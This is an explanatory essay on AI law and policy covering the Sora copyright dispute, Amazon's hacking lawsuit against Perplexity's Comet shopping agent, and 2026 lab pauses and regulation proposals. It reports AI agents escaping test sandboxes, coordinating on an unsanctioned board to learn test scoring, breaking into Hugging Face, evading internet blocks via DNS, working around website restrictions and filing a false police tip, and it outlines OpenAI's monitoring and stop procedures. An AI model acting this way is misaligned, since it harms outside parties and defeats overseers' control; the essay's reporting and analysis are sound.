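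Altman also argued that most rights holders would want their characters in Sora. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that far more of them had asked him to make sure Sora made enough videos of their characters than had asked for none, though he admitted that his sample was biased. He predicted that within a year or so rights holders would be complaining that OpenAI used their characters too little. OpenAI shut Sora down before anyone could test this prediction.

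Some people suspected a publicity stunt, including Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) reports that the company's general counsel, Che Chang, denied this and described a careful process of consulting rights holders before and after the release. Nobody outside the company can establish its motive. The app reached the top of Apple's chart while the characters were freely available, but it was still there several days after OpenAI added the filters, so its popularity did not depend entirely on the characters.

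Users who lost access to the characters complained, and one made a video in which Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to the blocks. Popular support had helped Uber, but it did little for OpenAI because the studios could sue.

### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

Disney, which had sent one of the strongest refusals, signed a licence in December 2025 that would let users make videos with characters including Mickey Mouse, Cinderella and Simba from early 2026. The agreement kept the division between characters and real people by excluding actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), it would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, instead of a cash fee for its characters.

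OpenAI's executives had been courting Disney since 2024, so the company did not need to launch Sora 2 to start talks. That weakens the reading of the deal as a reward for launching first, even though the licence came about ten weeks after the launch offended Disney. Lawyers interviewed by Lee and Masunaga suggested that Hollywood may have protested so hard partly to push OpenAI into licensing. If they are right, the opt-out may have mostly given Disney a grievance to bargain with.

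On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the Disney partnership ended with it. OpenAI said that it wanted to focus, that demand for computing power was growing, and that the team would turn to robotics research. Forbes had estimated the cost of running Sora at $15 million a day, and an executive had called it "completely unsustainable", according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). Copyright may have added to the difficulties, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason. The service went offline on 26 April.

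*Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) covers the app's shutdown, which did not remove the videos already in circulation. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by those videos still had no redress.

### Seedance 2.0

The same dispute broke out again before OpenAI had closed Sora. On 12 February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched a video generator called Seedance 2.0, and users were soon making clips of Hollywood characters. The MPA, which had taken six days to criticise Sora 2, issued a statement on launch day. Several studios, including Disney and Netflix, took action of their own over the following days.

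On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement", its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance then added safeguards in response to the MPA's comments. On 17 August the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding covering Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, according to Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026).

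OpenAI changed its policy before the MPA first spoke publicly, which probably helps explain why OpenAI received a statement and ByteDance a legal threat. Hollywood was also better prepared the second time. ByteDance had seen the reaction to Sora 2 and still launched without what the MPA considered meaningful safeguards. The Sora dispute ended in a policy change and a licence, so it produced no ruling that would have made a similar launch legally riskier.

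## AI agents that act on other people's websites

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task, deciding each step as it goes. On a website it can read pages, click links, fill in forms and pay for things. A crawler only copies pages, but an agent can place an order or file a report that somebody else has to deal with.

Two legal questions about agents remain open. One is whether a user's permission is enough when the website refuses the agent. In August 2026, an American appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon, but it decided the case on another point. The other question is who is responsible when an agent does something nobody told it to do. California raised that question in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents.

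### How a shopping agent works

Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains what happens when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The assistant takes a screenshot of the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Software there analyses the picture and sends back an instruction, such as which button to click.
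3. The browser carries out the instruction, so the request reaches Amazon from the user's own computer.

The cycle repeats until the task is done. If the user is logged in to Amazon, the assistant can also buy the item. Perplexity says passwords stay on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Every browser sends websites a short label identifying itself, called a user-agent string. Amazon says that Comet used Google Chrome's label, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

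### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's defence

Perplexity knew about Amazon's objections before it released Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traced the dispute to November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity service was ordering goods for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

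In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports, citing the complaint, that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours. Amazon sued on 4 November.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue if they have suffered enough loss. Amazon's complaint compared Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

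Perplexity replied that Comet's assistant works for the user. Unlike a crawler, which collects pages for the company that runs it, the assistant goes only where a customer sends it, to an account the customer already has. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes a blog post in which Perplexity accused Amazon of denying people the "right to hire labor". Perplexity also said that Amazon's real concern was its advertising, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product doesn't look at sponsored results.

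### The rulings so far

Amazon won the first ruling on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeal ruling against a company that had kept using Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, on this reasoning, Amazon could refuse the assistant access even if customers had let it into their accounts. Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

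About a week later, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker pointed out that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

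On 4 August all three judges agreed to cancel the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion relied on the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word means a person, and Smith held that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. In 2006 Google had won with a similar argument about its cached pages.

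Smith also reasoned that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused, and that Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of ordinary people who used an assistant in their own accounts. Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm too abstract, and Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company claimed, according to HaystackID. Smith added that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

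On 18 August Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, FindLaw (2026) reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, and the case went back to Chesney.

### Why the question of permission is still open

The appeals court decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon at all. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, the court therefore never reached the question of authorisation, including whether a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* is still good law, and a company whose agent visits websites from the company's own servers, as some agents do, could still lose under it.

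Much therefore depends on how a developer builds its agent, as it did on how Google designed its book snippets. But the limits on snippets protected authors from the harm they feared, whereas Amazon loses the same advertising whether a click comes from a customer's laptop or from a data centre.

Amazon can also rely on its contract with its customers. Smith noted that the ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal under the CFAA in 2022. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

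*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Smith had ruled only on the evidence before him, so new facts about how Comet works could reopen the computer-access claim. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents broke the conditions the customers had agreed to.

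The August ruling also moved some of the legal risk to users. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon can sue the customer. Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects websites to start pursuing individuals, as the recording industry once sued its own customers. Amazon has little reason to sue people who buy things from it, but a smaller website that dislikes agents may have less to lose by suing its users.

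### Should a website be able to refuse?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that agents create a security risk because they can read hidden instructions that criminals have planted in web pages. Security researchers had shown that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks, and a shop cannot watch for them if it cannot tell agents from people.

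The comparison with restaurants is imperfect, because a delivery app displays the restaurant's menu on its own platform, while Comet's users are already Amazon customers. If Amazon could exclude any software it disliked, it could keep out assistants that compare its prices with a rival's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy (2026), accepts that website operators need some power to repel attacks, but also that they will claim more of it than they need.

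Amazon's case is strongest on concealment. When an agent identifies itself, the website's owner and lawyers can respond openly, and identification takes the developer almost no effort. Amazon had already said no to Perplexity, so an honest label would have led to an immediate block. That explains the disguise but does not make it look better, especially if Perplexity had promised in 2024 to stay out. A company that believes users have a right to send agents could label its agent, accept the block and sue, although the legal basis would be uncertain.

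### Acts that nobody ordered

Comet's users had at least asked for the purchases. In several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents acted against outsiders without being told to.

The most serious incident was in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

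After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Android Authority. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a live connection. The models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that in one case a model stopped part of its attack after concluding that it had reached an account unrelated to the test.

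Anthropic could blame those incidents largely on the set-up, but it had less of an excuse for the ones it reported on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

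In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

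"Minimal harm" fairly describes one tip that nobody acted on. The delay is more worrying, because the police could not have known that the tip came from an AI model and depended on Anthropic to notice it and tell them. A victim of a more damaging act might never learn whom to sue. HaystackID describes a related problem for lawsuits over agents that customers use, where much of the evidence, such as the record of what the agent did, may be stored on the developer's servers and deleted on its normal schedule.

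Hacking law fits these incidents badly because the CFAA punishes intentional access, and apparently no person at either company intended the break-ins. Axios noted that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be concentrating on their assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own. Smith's answer in the Perplexity case, that the user did it, also helps little here because the developer was the user. The appeals court expressly left open whether a developer could be liable for its agent's actions under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as carelessness.

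### California's lawsuit and the SAFE AI Act

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The claim concerns what OpenAI did before the agents started work, not what an agent intended. Foreseeability is also central to ordinary negligence law, under which people are generally liable for harm they should have anticipated and failed to take reasonable care to prevent.

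OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", admitting that the incident was serious but not that the company was careless. It has since paused some of its training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

The state's best argument is that OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to break into computers, so an attack on a real one was the obvious danger. OpenAI had isolated the test, which suggests that it saw the risk. OpenAI could answer that isolating the test was reasonable care, and that few people would have predicted hundreds of agents coordinating through an improvised message board. A court would then have to decide how much isolation was enough, when the whole industry was still learning this. The July incidents at Anthropic could help OpenAI by suggesting that such failures were common among leading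 developers, or help the state by suggesting that they were not hard to imagine.

Congress could settle part of the question in advance. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would leave stronger state laws in place, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

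Such a rule is well justified when a developer runs the agent itself. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no contract with the developers and no way to supervise their agents, while the developers could limit what the agents reached and kept the records. The rule is harder to justify when a customer gives an agent reckless instructions, or when someone else modifies a model after downloading it. The developer may have had little control in those cases, and a rule that ignored this could discourage companies from publishing models.

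### How an agent should behave when the law is unclear

Lawsuits come after an agent has acted, so some researchers want developers to build respect for the law into the agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI system could follow the rules that would apply if it were human, even though the law does not treat it as a person. An agent marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect copyright. The researchers regard this as a minimum, to which developers can add other safeguards.

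The test works well for the clearest cases. A person who invented a tip about a murder or broke into a company's computers to learn how a test was marked would have no defence. The test does not settle the dispute over Comet, because people disagree about the human equivalent. Perplexity sees Comet as a personal assistant acting with the customer's permission, while Tung's question about the key suggests a stranger whom the customer has let into someone else's building.

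For cases the rules do not clearly cover, Kolt and colleagues propose using judges' methods, such as comparing the facts with earlier cases, reading the text closely or asking what the rule is for. But Chesney and Smith used these methods on the same facts and reached opposite results. An agent would also have to work out which country's law applied, which can depend on where the user, the developer and the website are.

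An agent that cannot tell whether an action is lawful therefore needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Kaba's letter for Amazon proposes that agents identify themselves and respect a website's decision about whether to admit them. This rule would have prevented most of the conduct that Anthropic reported in October, in which models went around a restriction. If it became permanent, it would give large websites a veto over any assistant that threatened their profits.

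A milder version would have the agent stop at an explicit refusal, relay it to the user and leave the next step to a person. The user loses a few minutes, and the developer can still challenge the refusal in court. The August ruling makes telling the user more important, because a customer who legally counts as the one entering the website should at least know that the owner has refused.

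## AI laboratories that held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI developers, held back several times. OpenAI twice paused training on its strongest models and limited who could use its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities. Both companies kept secret the weaknesses their models had found in internet encryption. No regulator had ordered any of this, just as nobody had ordered the geneticists' pause in 1974. But a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and by December both companies wanted rules that would bind everyone.

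### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had withheld a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs for its time, but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It feared that people would use the larger one to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

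By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that software could detect most, but not all, of its output. The delay gave researchers nearly nine months to study the smaller versions, but it could not stop others from reproducing the full model, and two graduate students built and published their own copy in August.

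### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in any research job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then let jobs resume one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones.

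OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should stop the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a rival that skipped it could spend that power on its models.

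These measures did not prevent another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the agent got out through a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It did far less harm than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but isolation from the internet was one of the safeguards OpenAI had promised to strengthen in August.

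OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. During the pause it postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because customers want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it, and such an agent may also look for a way round a security barrier.

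### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while training was still paused. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigation.

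This puts the burden of proof on the people who want a training run to continue. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that they may not become as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings its own complications.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A review must now take place before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also keeps frontier training off the live internet and now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because someone still has to give that order, the 30 minutes staff have to investigate an alarm may matter more than the 35 seconds.

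An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator, whereas OpenAI writes and judges its own safety cases. The September pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an embarrassing incident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because a safety case was unconvincing, if there had been no incident and a competitor was about to release a better model.

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow. It argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument became much weaker on 9 October, when Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

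### The encryption findings

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were separately testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) published the companies' joint statement about the findings on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the official post-quantum standards, which are newer, use different mathematics and were designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

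*The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the US government's communications, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary of the report, the agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

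The companies promptly told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they announced no pause and defended the testing as normal practice, because people trust a cipher only after experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it.

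Whatever the NSA asked for, it might not have had the legal power to require it. The government can classify its own secrets, but an order that stopped private researchers from studying mathematics or publishing the results would raise free speech questions that American courts have not settled.

Anthropic had published similar work in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The withheld work seems to differ because people now depend on the weak systems, so publishing the method would help criminals before anyone could switch.

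Replacing those systems takes years, and the secrecy is meant to provide some of that time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move to post-quantum methods in several years, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate transition to protect national security systems, and eight large technology companies urged everyone to hurry. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods secure web traffic, online banking and card payments.

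It is hard to warn people about a secret without revealing part of it. Attackers who read Prince's post learned which methods to study and that somebody had already succeeded, but the public learned too little to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

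Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their joint statement.

The argument against a pause is strong for flaws that already exist, because a pause would leave them in place and stop only the researchers willing to report them. The best argument for a pause is that a working attack can leak, so a few months without one would be valuable if no rival were close to developing one. The companies may also know more than outsiders about how close rivals are. But nobody can verify that foreign laboratories have stopped looking, and defenders who stop will not know what else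 they need to replace. It is probably better to continue the research and restrict the results, as the companies have done.

### Astra's restricted abilities

OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, sort dangerous capabilities into levels. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

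OpenAI still planned to release the model widely. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first reserve the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explained the thinking behind such restrictions. It described a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

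Restricted access is easier to justify for Astra than it was for GPT-2. Anyone who downloads a model keeps it for good, so each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible. Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can widen or narrow access as it learns more. The danger is also better established. OpenAI only guessed at how people might misuse GPT-2, but by the time it restricted Astra, its agents had already broken into another company.

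The main objection is that OpenAI chooses the defenders. It is more likely to trust a large bank's security team than an independent researcher or a small hospital, although both need protection. A company preparing to sell shares also benefits when people hear that its product is almost too powerful to release. The restriction may still be necessary, but this incentive is a reason to have outsiders test the claim.

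### Proposals to make waiting a rule

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing more in safety was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace at which the most advanced models are developed more generally.

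The limit on self-improvement is the most specific of these. Developers increasingly use their newest model to help build the next one. If each model arrives faster than the one before, people may not have time to discover that a model is untrustworthy before it has helped build its successor. Amodei proposes a gap of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much stronger model to help build the next.

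Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei said this wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

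The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly little. In September he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would pass before self-improvement reached a decisive level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay. Both totals overstate the effect, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. The rule also depends on distinguishing research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer,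 and the same experiment can do both.

Amodei rejects a complete stop. He argues that it is not feasible, that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Häggström's metaphor leaves out the other drivers on the road, but Amodei does not say who would make that judgment about safety.

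Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act allows a block but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
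- The SAFE AI Act, the draft that would also make developers liable for their agents, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not know in advance exactly what would get its model blocked. Flexible standards such as fair use have the same problem. The MONITOR Act is closer to the rules for new medicines. But approval before release would not have prevented the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses, because those agents escaped during testing and training. A rule about self-improvement, or about evaluators inside the company, would apply earlier.

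### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A developer that holds back alone falls behind its competitors, and OpenAI has used this to argue for shared rules. It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one shared metric.

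Competition law makes this harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own product for any reason, and rivals may copy its decision, but they risk breaking the law if they promise each other to wait. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Customers could argue that a joint delay restricts output, and they can sue for three times their losses.

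Safety is a weaker defence in competition law than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can make an exception. The EU treaty's rule on cartels expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission used it in 2021 to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

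The carmakers agreed to make their products less clean than they could have been, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to make theirs safer, and that difference ought to count in the developers' favor. Industries also often write joint safety standards, which courts usually tolerate if the process is fair and the standard has a technical basis. A promise to pause when a model fails a specified test looks like such a standard, but a general promise to go more slowly looks much more like a cartel.

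In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) described four ways developers could stop together after finding a dangerous capability, and recognised competition law as an obstacle. The legal risk varies greatly among the four.

| Form of pause | How it works | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, if there is no private understanding |
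| Agreed | Developers promise each other to pause under set conditions | High without official backing |
| Shared auditor | Developers agree to pause if one auditor finds that any of their models fails | Still serious, though an independent test helps the defence |
| Required by law | The government orders tests and pauses | Little or none |

OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily in 2026. Their chief executives have praised each other's restraint in public posts, which a plaintiff might treat as signals between rivals. But the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, so a plaintiff would need more evidence than those posts.

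The companies have lawful ways to cooperate. Rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would benefit them. They can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a plan, although the letter does not stop customers from suing. During the pandemic in 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to protect medical suppliers that coordinated under its supervision. But in December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines that had explained since 2000 how they judged collaborations between competitors.

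This uncertainty gives developers another reason to want the government involved. Amodei's September plan would have democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI development together, and OpenAI's October paper combines collective action by the laboratories with government help in monitoring and coordination. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. An agreement supervised by officials would be much safer legally than one executives reach among themselves. It would also be easier to check, since no company now has a reliable way to confirm that another has paused.

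### Is caution a way to avoid regulation?

Some scholars suspect that voluntary safety measures serve the companies that adopt them. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies a theory that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed for file-sharing programs such as Napster. Wu distinguished technology that helps a company avoid existing law from efforts, mainly lobbying, to change the law. Yew and Judge argue that safety tests can also change the law. When a company tests its own models and promises to act on the results, legislators come to see the company as the expert and begin to see self-regulation as sufficient.

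Yew and Judge's best evidence comes from the companies' lobbying. In 2024 Amodei commented on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that the science of testing models was so new that legislators should avoid writing detailed rules too early. OpenAI had told the government in 2023 to concentrate on improving the tests. Yew and Judge argue that a safety measure can protect the public and also help to keep binding rules away. They do not claim that such measures fail to work or that companies are insincere.

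Companies that now ask for binding rules are also accused of seeking to benefit from them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Leading companies can afford evaluators and audits that might ruin a small competitor, so they may gain from laws that look burdensome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is pushing companies towards danger, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei offered to help set the race's speed.

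Amodei's main reply is that voluntary restraint spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce. Anthropic can also point out that it has accepted some of its own proposals, including evaluators inside the company, before any law required them.

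The waiting period is also an odd way for a company to shut out competitors. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders first and give the companies behind them time to catch up. Sacks's complaint fits audits and risk assessments better, unless the law exempts small developers.

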